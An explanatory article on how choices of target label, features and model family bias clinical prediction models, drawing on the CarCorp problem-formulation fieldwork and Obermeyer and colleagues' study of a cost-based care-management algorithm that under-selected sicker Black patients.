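# How the choice of labels, inputs and algorithms introduces bias into clinical AI

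## How can a model trained on representative data still be unfair?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses information about a patient to estimate the chance that they have a disease or will develop some outcome later. Statisticians have long built these models with regression, but developers increasingly use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past patients' data. Doctors and health systems use the estimates to decide whom to test, treat, refer or enrol in extra care. In the United States, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023, according to ASTP, the federal office for health information technology.

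When a model serves some groups of patients worse than others, the cause is often that its training data include too few of them, such as too few women, Black patients or people from rural hospitals. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2020) cites a model for acute kidney injury that performed worse for women, who made up only 6.38% of the patients in its training data. Data are representative when each group appears in the proportion and variety found among the patients the model will serve. A model trained on representative data can still treat groups unequally because of what its developers chose to do with the data.

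### From aim to decision

Women with an ovarian tumour should have advanced surgery if the tumour is malignant and conservative surgery if it is benign. A model called ADNEX supports that decision by estimating the chance of malignancy before the operation. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX as its worked example.

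The developers must then pick a label, or target variable, which is the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. For ADNEX, the label is whether the tumour was malignant, which is very close to what the surgeon wants to know. Many other aims involve constructs such as health need, severity and pain, which people care about but which may not appear in any record. A developer who wants to predict a construct has to use a proxy, a recorded variable that stands in for it, such as a diagnosis code in place of a disease or a bill in place of an amount of illness. Turning a broad aim into a specific variable is called problem formulation, which Samir Passi and Solon Barocas have studied inside a company.

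Features are the input variables a model uses to make predictions, such as age, diagnoses, blood tests, images and past bills. Choosing, combining and transforming them before training is called feature engineering. In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Mitchell, Potash and colleagues point out that one person may have a higher predicted value than another with one set of features and a lower one with a different set.

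The developers also choose a model family, the general type of model. Linear regression gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. Boosted trees combine many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it, and neural networks pass the data through layers of simple calculations. During training, software adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels of past patients as closely as possible, and the developers must choose how to measure that fit. Chen and colleagues note that minimising the squared error aims predictions at the mean of the label, while minimising the absolute error aims them at the median. For hospital bills, a few very expensive patients can raise the mean well above the median.

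Developers then test the model on patients who were not in its training data. These may be patients from a portion of the original data that developers held back (the test set) or, for a stricter test, patients from another place or period. One common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91 among 894 women whom researchers recruited after its development. Because the AUC depends only on ranking, dividing every risk estimate by 100 would not change it, but women at very high risk of cancer would then appear safe.

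The AUC does not measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted and observed values. Of the patients given a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 should turn out to have the disease. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in Britain. Their AUCs were nearly identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. With a cut-off at 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, while NICE Framingham would select 206.

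That 20% is a decision threshold, the predicted risk at which clinicians act. Setting it means weighing one harm against another. The usual threshold for ADNEX is 10%, which accepts up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%.

The last stage is use, when staff may follow the estimate, overrule it, or apply it to a question the developers never had in mind. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) treats this last kind of use as a separate source of harm.

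### Bias from sampling and bias from design

Suresh and Guttag describe two hypothetical engineers. One is building a smile detector that too often misses women's smiles. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. The other is building a program that predicts how suitable job candidates are, trained on past ratings by human assessors. It also underrates women, but collecting more women's files doesn't help, because the ratings are a biased proxy for actual qualification and those in the new files have the same bias.

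Let Y be the construct, and let t be the function that turns it into the recorded label, Ŷ = t(Y). A separate function, s, determines which people enter the data. Collecting data on more people changes s but not t. As the data grow, random noise from t averages out, but any differences in how t works across groups remain.

Sampling bias is a mismatch between the people in the data and the people the model will serve. Better sampling can fix it. Better sampling can also help when a representative dataset includes too few people from a small group. A group that makes up 5% of patients will make up 5% of such a dataset, which may not be enough for a model to learn the group's patterns. Bias from design choices has different remedies because it comes from the label, the features or the way the model learns. For example, HbA1c, a blood test that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, appears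 to differ in complex ways across ethnic groups and between the sexes. A single model of diabetic complications may therefore not be the best model for any group, even if the training data includes equal numbers of each.

Labels belong partly to the data and partly to the design of the model. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (Kulkarni and Visweswaran, 2026) classes biased labels as a fault of data curation, and uses "model architecture" only for choices made in training, such as rewarding a model only for its average performance. But a bill can be an accurate record of what an insurer paid, and it becomes a biased measure only when someone decides to use it to measure illness. Choosing a different label from the same records would produce a different model.

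In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of bias by training models on deliberately damaged data and testing them on undamaged data. One dataset contained chest X-rays, a little under half of them from women. With the original training data, the share of diseased patients the model caught differed by 0.01 between men and women. Removing every woman from the training data widened this gap to 0.06. Keeping the women but changing a fifth of their positive labels to negative widened it to 0.09, and changing all of them widened it to 0.48.

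One study concludes that the research literature overemphasises under-representation, and the X-ray results support this. Sampling did matter in a dataset of incomes, where removing women raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21. But adding people whose labels are already biased may not reduce the gap. With a fifth of the positive labels flipped, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training altogether produced a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, although in five of those six the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. The experiment also used a test set whose labels were free of the bias under study, which hospitals usually lack.

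### An invented example

In this invented example, groups A and B have 1,000 patients each. In each group, 900 patients have five or fewer chronic conditions, 40 have six, 30 have seven, and 30 have eight or more. A health system wants to give extra nursing support to its sickest patients. It has no direct record of need, so its developers train a model to predict next year's spending instead. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found the same substitution in a real care-management algorithm in 2019. The system spends $1,000 per condition on patients in group A but only $750 in group B, where people have more trouble getting appointments.

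Suppose the model predicts cost perfectly. If spending is steady from year to year, it can do this from last year's bill alone, without data on who belongs to which group. The programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of $6,000 or more.

| Chronic conditions | Cost in group A | Admitted? | Cost in group B | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5,000 | No | $3,750 | No |
| 6 | $6,000 | Yes | $4,500 | No |
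| 7 | $7,000 | Yes | $5,250 | No |
| 8 | $8,000 | Yes | $6,000 | Yes |

The programme admits patients in group A once they have six conditions, but patients in group B need eight. It takes 100 people from A and 30 from B, leaving out 70 people in B who are as sick as people it accepts from A.

The model scores perfectly on the usual measures. It is calibrated for cost, since patients in both groups with a predicted cost of $6,000 do cost $6,000. Its AUC for identifying patients who will cost at least $6,000 is 1 in both A and B. It makes no false alarms and misses none of these patients, but only patients with high costs can count as missed.

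More data from group B would not help. With 2,000 patients from B instead of 1,000, the programme would admit 60, which is still 3%. In the symbols above, t(Y) is 1,000Y in group A and 750Y in group B, and extra patients would only make the estimate of $750 more precise. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) write in *Fairness and Machine Learning* that biases in the definition of the target variable are "guaranteed to bias the predictions relative to the actual construct".

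A test set would not reveal the problem either, because the patients held back from training are also labelled by cost, and their bills match the predictions exactly. Testing the model at a second hospital with the same spending pattern would give the same result. An auditor could notice that the programme admits 10% of group A and 3% of group B, but the cost records would seem to explain the gap completely, since fewer people in B cost $6,000. Only another measure of need, here the count of conditions, shows that equally sick patients are treated differently. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes bias from mismeasured proxies as harder to detect than other kinds. The trade outlet Healthcare Dive reports that 74% of American hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 checked it for bias, but a check that compared predictions with recorded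 spending would pass this model.

### What "unfair" means

The model is unfair in the sense that it treats equally sick patients differently. This standard refers to the construct, sickness itself, so applying it requires a measure of sickness other than the label. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about formal fairness tests in general, which assume that the target is adequate.

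Other fairness criteria require equal calibration across groups, equal AUC, equal rates of missed cases or false alarms, or equal shares of patients selected. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) found 63 such metrics in 42 papers and no widely accepted definition. Of the 63, 48 compare a model's performance between groups, which makes sense only if one accepts the recorded outcomes as a fair reference. The criteria can also conflict. If an outcome is more common in one of two groups, a calibrated model will have different error rates in them unless it predicts perfectly.

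Even with representative patients, who gets help in the invented programme also depends on what the developers choose to predict, which inputs they use and which kind of model they fit. If they had given the model only the number of conditions, it would have learned the average cost of $875 per condition and admitted patients from both groups at seven conditions. That is fairer to the sick, but the model would look worse on the test set because it underestimates costs in A and overestimates them in B. If the developers then added group membership as a feature and fitted a plain linear regression, the model could add or subtract a fixed sum for each group but could not learn a separate cost per condition for each. If patients average two conditions, it would admit A at seven and B at eight. Boosted trees, given the same two features and enough data, can learn both costs per condition and would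 again admit A at six and B at eight. If the developers had instead trained the model to predict the number of conditions, an accurate model would have admitted both groups at the same level of illness.

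## How does a clinical aim become a variable that a model can predict?

Hospital managers usually state their aims in broad terms, such as finding the sickest patients or preventing avoidable admissions. Someone must then decide which recorded variable will stand for the aim. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe how staff at one American company made such decisions. They argue that whether people consider a project fair often depends as much on these decisions as on the finished model.

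*Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, uses hiring as an example. An employer wants "good" employees, but personnel files don't record who is "good". If the employer means personable sales staff, it has to decide what counts as personable and how to measure it. Sales figures are easier to monitor, so the employer may define a good employee as someone with high predicted sales, and hiring becomes a problem of predicting sales. The testimony argues that reasonable people will disagree about such definitions, that each one can affect legally protected groups to a greater or lesser degree, and that employers can avoid those effects only if they consider them from the outset.

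### Why the target affects fairness

Passi and Barocas give three reasons why the choice of target can make a model unfair. They draw on an essay about American employment law, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016).

The target may be unevenly distributed across groups. An employer may have a sound reason for seeking a quality that is more common in one group. Or it may have deliberately picked that quality as a stand-in for race or sex, which would be illegal but hard to prove. It may also have overlooked another target that would serve the business equally well and exclude fewer people in the disadvantaged group. In medicine, an uneven target is often correct. If kidney failure is more common in one group, an accurate model should flag more people in that group.

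Another reason is that records may measure the target less accurately for some groups. Developers of policing software often use arrests as a proxy for crime, although arrests are a racially biased record of who commits crimes. A model trained on arrests learns that bias. Its developers will probably test it on arrests too, so the test won't reveal its errors in predicting crime. The invented care programme that used spending to measure illness had the same fault.

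A target may also be harder to predict for some groups with the features available, even when every label is right. For example, a hospital may record all strokes correctly, but if patients in one group have made few earlier visits, the model has less information about them and may make more mistakes. Unlike a biased label, this problem would show up in an ordinary test that compared errors between groups.

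An aim can also be objectionable before anyone chooses a variable. Some American universities use models to find the smallest discount that will persuade each applicant to enrol. A university can split a $20,000 scholarship, enough for one poor student's full tuition, into four smaller awards for wealthier students who will pay the rest, and gain an extra $240,000 over four years. Passi and Barocas cite one writer who blames the goal and another who blames data mining for encouraging it. They think both leave out the work in between, in which staff decide what a good student is and how to weigh quality against cost and diversity.

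### From lead quality to a credit score

To observe that work, one of the two authors spent June to November 2017 as a data scientist at a company they call DataVector, a multibillion-dollar e-commerce and media business with subsidiaries in fields such as health and cars. The researcher conducted more than 50 interviews and wrote over 400 pages of field notes. The paper describes a project at one subsidiary, "CarCorp", which sold car dealers the details of people looking for loans. These people, or "leads", had short credit histories or low credit scores, roughly 300 to 600.

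CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought it depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the desired car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they narrowed this down to "financeability", meaning whether the person could get finance.

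Dealers had different rules for approving loans, however, so one might finance a person whom another would turn down. The teams therefore decided to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve a loan, and they needed dealers' past decisions as labels. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads that year, but few dealers reported whom they had approved, and CarCorp had little to offer them in return for the information. The data scientists advised the company to start collecting it. Meanwhile, the teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

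They settled on credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. CarCorp could not legally get exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent, and people had no reason to give it, since CarCorp did not make loans. But it had approximate score ranges for about 10% of its leads, from business partners and lending agencies, and adding these ranges as a feature had improved its predictions of financeability. The business team now asked whether machine learning could predict the ranges for the other 90%, which would make the ranges the target rather than an input.

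Different suppliers divided the credit score scale into different ranges. One might use 476–525 and another 451–500, so the ranges overlapped and could not serve as labels. Market analysis and word of mouth in the trade suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of a loan. Using 500 as the only cutoff let the data scientist put most of the ranges into two groups without reconciling them, and a good lead became someone with a credit score above 500.

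Many people scored between 476 and 525, close to the convenient cut-off of 500, and these borderline cases mattered most to the business. The data scientist's models could separate those above the cut-off from those below it only slightly better than a coin flip. He tried free tax data by postal area, but it did not help. The company could have bought more detailed data from Experian, a credit bureau, but he could not tell beforehand whether it would help, and the description on Experian's website did not convince him. Two months later the company halted the project.

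The data scientist blamed the data, while a business analyst blamed the problem itself. Everyone in the data had trouble borrowing, he said, and a bad score could have thousands of causes, including divorce, gambling and unstable income, many of them unrecorded. Passi and Barocas point out that he was explaining why scores near 500 were hard to predict. By then, he was judging the project by its latest target instead of the original goal of better leads.

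### Negotiated formulations and chains of proxies

CRISP-DM, a standard industry guide to data mining, puts problem definition in the first phase of a project, when staff convert a business objective into a technical problem, but it explains little about how to do this. Passi and Barocas found that CarCorp's staff kept revising the problem as they learned what data they had and what their models could predict. Passi and Barocas call the result a negotiated translation because it depended on several people's judgement and on the available data and methods. The staff sought better leads throughout, but what that meant in practice changed with each new target.

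They also describe the result as a chain of proxies. The credit score stood in for a dealer's decision, which stood in for financeability, which stood in for quality. Quality mattered to CarCorp mainly because it kept dealers as customers. Each step made sense to the people who took it, but the errors could add up. A dealer might finance someone with a score of 480 and refuse someone with 520, so a model that always predicted correctly whether a score was above or below 500 would still sometimes be wrong about the loan.

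The two formulations would also have treated borrowers differently. With matching, almost everyone would have had some chance of reaching a dealer, because the system would have looked for the dealer most likely to lend to them. With the credit-score target, CarCorp would have excluded everyone with a score below 500, including people some dealers would have financed. Matching therefore seems fairer, but a matching model learns from dealers' past decisions and would repeat any prejudice in them, while the credit-score model might send dealers people unlike those they had financed before.

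Passi and Barocas therefore do not call either formulation simply fairer. Someone who wants to give each borrower the best chance of a loan may prefer matching, while someone who wants to counter dealers' biases may prefer the credit score. Using the credit score would counter those biases only if credit scores are less biased than dealers, which the fieldwork did not test. But measuring accuracy could not settle the disagreement, because it is about what the system is for.

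The staff did not explicitly debate these ethical questions. Business needs, missing data, the cost of new data and the type of prediction task influenced the target much more than their moral views did. Passi and Barocas think every formulation is partial, so they do not criticise the staff for failing to find a perfect one. They want people to examine these choices while a project is under way. Quoting a 2017 paper that Barocas co-wrote, they warn that teams make many such decisions early and quickly, before they know whether the project will succeed, and rarely revisit them.

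### A parallel chain in a hospital

Clinical developers can replace a broad aim with one that is easier to measure. *Experimenting on the Enactment of Predictive AI* (Henriksen and Olesen, 2021) is a study of a group in Scandinavia who wanted to make health care more proactive. They planned a system to help clinicians prevent unplanned hospital stays, which are much easier to count than proactive care.

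Suppose a hospital has a few nurses who can visit patients at home, and its managers want to "help the patients who need it most". The developers might go through the following stages.

| What "need" means | Why the developers choose it | Whom it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Getting seriously worse within a year | Need has no agreed measure | People in stable but poor health whom a nurse could help |
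| An unplanned hospital admission | Records show admissions more reliably than worsening health | People who get worse but stay at home |
| An unplanned admission to this hospital | The developers cannot get other hospitals' records | People who go to another hospital |

Each step has a practical reason, but together the steps can lose more patients from one group than from another. Suppose that 1,000 patients in each of groups A and B get seriously worse. In group A, 80% enter a hospital, and 90% of those go to the hospital building the model. In group B, where more people live far away, the figures are 60% and 70%. The final label counts 720 patients in group A (0.8 × 0.9) but only 420 in group B (0.6 × 0.7). The gap between the groups is 20 percentage points at each step, but 30 across both.

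All three of Passi and Barocas's reasons can apply here. Group B might have more people who get worse, in which case a fair programme should select more people from that group. The label undercounts those who get worse, which reduces the number selected. If patients in group B have less information in their medical records, the model will also predict their admissions less accurately.

The developers could avoid some of these losses with a different target. Spending is attractive because an insurer's bills cover every hospital, and developers of real care programmes have used it. They could also train the model on nurses' past referrals but, as in CarCorp's matching plan, the model would copy experienced people's prejudices as well as their judgement. A model that predicts admissions would not depend on the nurses' opinions, but it would miss people whom a nurse would have recognised as needing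 help. As at CarCorp, choosing between these targets means deciding which failure is worse.

In medicine, care also changes the outcome. The hospital wants to know who would get worse without a nurse's visits, but its records show what happened to patients with the care they received. A frail patient whose family doctor visits every week may stay out of hospital and so seem to need little help. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this kind of mismatch target specification bias. It arises because decision-makers usually want to predict what would happen under different circumstances, while the recorded target reflects actual ones. Tal argues that the bias would persist even with complete data and no health disparities, and that it makes models seem more accurate than they are.

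### How well the account fits health care

The evidence from CarCorp is limited. It comes mainly from one project outside medicine, which Passi and Barocas chose because the work of formulating the problem was especially visible there. They report similar patterns in several other projects at the company. CarCorp halted the project, so no model affected any borrower. The researchers could describe how each target might affect people, but they did not measure how many people would gain or lose, or whether the effects would differ by race or sex. They drew their three reasons from earlier theoretical work, not from the fieldwork.

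Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examined eight cases in which institutions used predictions to make decisions, and found that a mismatch between target and construct was one of the recurring shortcomings. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers end up with such targets. It draws on interviews with 15 data scientists, seven in health care and eight in education, about targets they had chosen in past projects. "Bricolage" means making something from whatever materials are at hand.

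The interviews support the claim that data scientists revise the target as they go. One health researcher wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with a cardiovascular outcome. It was hard to predict, so the researcher switched to a measure of kidney function, which was closely related to the blood markers in the data. A patient whose diabetes had damaged the heart but not the kidneys would no longer count as having complications. The markers were also so close to the new outcome's definition that it was unclear whether the model was predicting anything of substance. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about it in a model for clinical use.

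Guerdan and colleagues call this move swapping, and say that CarCorp's staff did the same. They found four other strategies:

- Piggybacking means reusing a target from an earlier project. One health data scientist checked whether the share of patients with a certain diagnosis code matched the known prevalence of the disease. A large mismatch was a sign that existing definitions would not work.
- Composing means combining several outcomes. Another participant described it as common in the medical industry to train separate models for outcomes such as cost and readmission and then merge their predictions into one score.
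- Bridging means predicting something cheap and plentiful, then checking the predictions against a better measure that exists for only a few people. A maker of teaching software did this with pupils' first lessons and a small number of reading tests.
- Refining means adjusting a definition. A data scientist working on animal health went through 20 to 30 rounds with vets to define diseases such as diabetes in dogs.

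The data scientists judged a possible target by whether it measured the right construct (validity), how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, what resources it required, and whether it would work in other places. They were often willing to relax their standards for validity but had firmer ones for predictive performance. One of the education researchers used an AUC of 0.7 as the threshold for going ahead with a project. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that performance is easier to enforce because a single number can express it, while judging validity requires several kinds of evidence.

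This pattern favours targets that are easy to predict, and some biased targets are very easy to predict. In the invented programme that used spending, last year's bills predicted next year's perfectly, so the model would have passed any AUC threshold. A model that predicted a truer measure of illness might have failed, because that measure would have more random variation from year to year.

Practical pressures dominated at CarCorp, but many of the data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed thought carefully about whether a target measured the right thing, even if they did not use formal measurement terms. One was building a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease in a general clinic. The model predicted test results accurately. Then the data scientist realised that doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already seemed ill, whereas the clinic would use the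 model on everyone. The team considered several workarounds, but none seemed feasible, so it gave up the project.

Unlike CarCorp, which stopped because its model performed badly, the coeliac team stopped even though its model performed well. The team had strong support from others in the organisation, and the model's test results did not reveal the flaw. The data scientist noticed it because of a personal interest in biostatistics, and came across case-control methods, established statistical techniques that suited the problem, only after the project had ended. Whether a team catches such a flaw may therefore depend on who is in it.

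Guerdan and colleagues also asked participants in health care to imagine a model that would help emergency staff identify patients with high "medical acuity", meaning the most serious conditions. The available targets were admission to hospital, a return to the emergency department within three days, death in hospital, a stay of 12 hours, and admission to intensive care within 12 hours. One participant objected that a patient might spend 12 hours in the department because of crowding or staff shortages, however ill they were. If crowding is worse at hospitals that serve poorer areas, a model trained on length of stay could overstate how ill their patients are. Testing the model against only one of these outcomes would not show which is the best target. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that the results of such tests can depend heavily on which reasonable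 proxy the tester picks.

Fairness between groups is not among the five criteria. Its absence fits Passi and Barocas's observation that CarCorp's staff did not discuss the ethics of their targets, but is weak support for it, because the main interview questions were about how participants chose a target and knew it was the right one, and did not mention fairness. Participants could also have considered fairness part of validity. However, a target can seem valid overall and still fail one group. The data scientist who worked on animal diseases accepted that 10% of them would be mislabelled, as long as the definitions covered the main features. In a human hospital, a 10% error rate would be much more worrying if most of the errors affected the same group of patients.

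The sample was small, and Guerdan and colleagues recruited it from their own professional networks. Many of the examples they quote come from very experienced people, and novices may be less careful. The study also relied on data scientists' memories of working with clinicians and did not include the clinicians' own accounts.

Clinicians can have a much larger role than the car dealers had at CarCorp. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) describes Sepsis Watch, a hospital tool for sepsis, which is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The paper cites Passi and Barocas and stresses that the hospital's frontline clinicians defined the problem. The developers worked with clinicians from the beginning and used local patients' data, which gave them a better chance of choosing a target that matched a real clinical decision.

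Clinical expertise does not remove the need to negotiate, though. *Position* (2026), a paper on how people create "ground truth" labels, which developers treat as the correct answers, summarises several field studies in medicine. In one, Zając and colleagues (2023) found that regulations, commercial demands and disagreements between different kinds of experts influenced the labels. Another, from 2021, found that labels captured clinicians' conclusions but not the practical know-how behind them. Clinicians also define problems based on the patients they see, and may overlook those who never reach the hospital.

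## What happened when spending was used to measure health need?

American health systems run care management programmes for patients with complex illnesses. Dedicated nurses coordinate each patient's treatment, and patients get extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to decide who gets one. By industry estimates, such software was scoring about 200 million people a year in the United States in 2019. Its developers usually trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

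In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these products. Outside researchers can rarely do this because vendors keep their software secret. This team had the algorithm's inputs, label and scores, as well as the patients' medical records, so it could trace an unequal result to the choice that caused it.

### How the algorithm selected patients

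The patients received primary care through a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The researchers mainly compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White and no other race. All had insurance, 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Many patients appeared in more than one year, so the researchers counted patient-years, with 11,929 for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients.

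The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, which listed age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The developers had deliberately left race out. The label was total medical spending in the following year.

The health system automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their primary care doctors and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

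### Calibrated for cost but not for illness

Let R be the risk score and Y an outcome. The researchers treated a score as unbiased for Y if Black and White patients with the same score had the same average outcome:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Black and White patients with similar scores had similar later health care costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked the algorithm only against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have found little wrong.

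Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, a difference that the researchers associated with 7.6% higher mortality, and their HbA1c was 0.6 percentage points higher. HbA1c can differ between ethnic groups even when blood sugar is the same, which may explain part of the HbA1c gap but not the blood pressure gap.

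The cause was a difference in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. Black patients might have had illnesses that were cheaper to treat, so the researchers also compared patients with the same specific illnesses, and the gap shrank to $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

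Insured patients can still face barriers to care. Obermeyer and colleagues point to transport, work and childcare, as well as Black patients' lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues did not estimate how much each factor contributed to the spending gap at this hospital.

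Black patients cost more than White patients on average, at $8,442 against $7,540 a year, because they were sicker. They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. A hospital that checked only for equal selection rates might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them. The difference in selection rates was a clue to the bias in the invented programme, where both groups were equally ill, but it was misleading here because Black patients were sicker.

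### How many more Black patients should have qualified?

The researchers simulated a programme that removed the gap in illness between Black and White patients at the selection threshold. They compared White patients above the 97th percentile with Black patients below it, and swapped the two whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until patients at the threshold were equally ill, which raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

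The 46.5% figure measures the disparity, not the result a hospital should expect from a better label. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which nobody knows when choosing whom to enrol. It also swapped patients in only one direction, so a very sick White patient just below the threshold stayed out.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested the effect of changing the label. They trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the hospital's data, again without race, and tested them on the remaining third. The first model predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's predictions.

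| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the three models' overall performance as similar, although there was a trade-off. The patients whom the chronic conditions model selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs, about a quarter less than those whom the total cost model selected, but for about 40% more of the chronic conditions. The two groups accounted for similar shares of avoidable costs, at 18.2% and 18.7% respectively. A health system that wanted to prevent emergencies could therefore have used either model with nearly the same success, but the chronic conditions model would have put almost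 twice as many Black patients in the top group.

### Did doctors correct the scores?

The study did not name the algorithm's maker, but Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* identified it as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. UnitedHealth responded that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost" and that health systems should combine it with other information, especially doctors' knowledge of their patients. An industry analyst asked whether the problem was the tool or how this one hospital had used it.

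The hospital's enrolment records allow a partial test of that defence. Enrolled patients made up 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of them were Black. When the researchers simulated random enrolment within each percentile of the score, keeping the real enrolment rate for that percentile, 18.3% of the simulated group were Black. The difference was small enough to be chance (P = 0.83).

Doctors could have enrolled a higher proportion of Black patients even with the existing scores. If the programme had enrolled the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each score percentile, 26.9% of those enrolled would have been Black. If it had ignored the scores and enrolled the patients with the most predicted conditions overall, the figure would have been 29.2%.

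The real programme did not enrol sicker patients than the random draw either. Its patients accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4% in the random simulation and 6.4% when the simulation picked the sickest patients within each percentile. This does not prove that doctors chose badly, because enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended, and doctors may have looked for people who seemed likely to benefit or take part. But their judgement did not remove the disparity, which it would have had to do for UnitedHealth's defence to hold.

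### The manufacturer's own test

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients across the dataset had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores.

The researchers and the company then tried a new label that combined predictions of health and cost. They kept the same sample, inputs and training process, and still excluded race. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias, since it was the only thing that changed. The result also shows that a developer does not have to ignore cost altogether. However, the test compared scores in existing data and did not follow patients to see whether the new scores led to better care.

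### Do other cost models have the same bias?

The US government's Medical Expenditure Panel Survey follows households for two years and represents the country's civilian population outside institutions. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy (2019) used the survey to predict who would be among the 10% with the highest spending in the second year. They trained a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, on people who joined the survey in 2014 and tested it on those who joined in 2015.

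The model flagged 6.8% of Black people and 10.7% of White people. The Black people it flagged were sicker than the White people it flagged, with an average of 5.18 chronic conditions against 4.89. They also rated their own health as worse and spent about twice as many nights in hospital the following year. The bias is therefore not limited to one hospital or vendor. Unlike in the hospital data, Black people in the survey spent less overall than White people ($4,000 against $5,900 a year), which helps explain why the model flagged a smaller share of them.

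The survey researchers, Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy, tried two remedies. In one, they kept the cost label but used reweighing, which gives some training records more weight than others so that race and high spending are no longer associated. The model then flagged 11.0% of Black people and 9.9% of White people, and most of the gaps in illness narrowed. Balanced accuracy, the average of the model's success rates for high-cost people and for everyone else, fell from just under 73% to just over 71%.

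Singh (2020), in *Algorithmic Selection of Patients for Case Management*, changed the label instead. The new model predicted whether a person would have at least one hospital stay or two emergency visits. It flagged 11.2% of Black people and 9.7% of White people, and the Black and White people it flagged were about equally ill.

Reweighing and changing the label gave similar results, but the reasoning behind them differs. Reweighing balances the groups without measuring illness, so it would make the same adjustment if one group spent less simply because it was healthier. Changing the label helps only if the new label is closer to need than spending is. Reweighing may still be useful where an insurer insists on predicting cost.

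A test of another vendor's models found no racial gap. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) examined two models that predict Medicare patients' costs and are sold by their own firm, the actuarial consultancy Milliman. They scored people on their 2016 claims and counted the chronic conditions in their 2017 claims. They matched Black and White patients by age, with 135,247 people in each group. In the top 3% of one model's scores, White patients had an average of 21.7 conditions and Black patients had 21.5.

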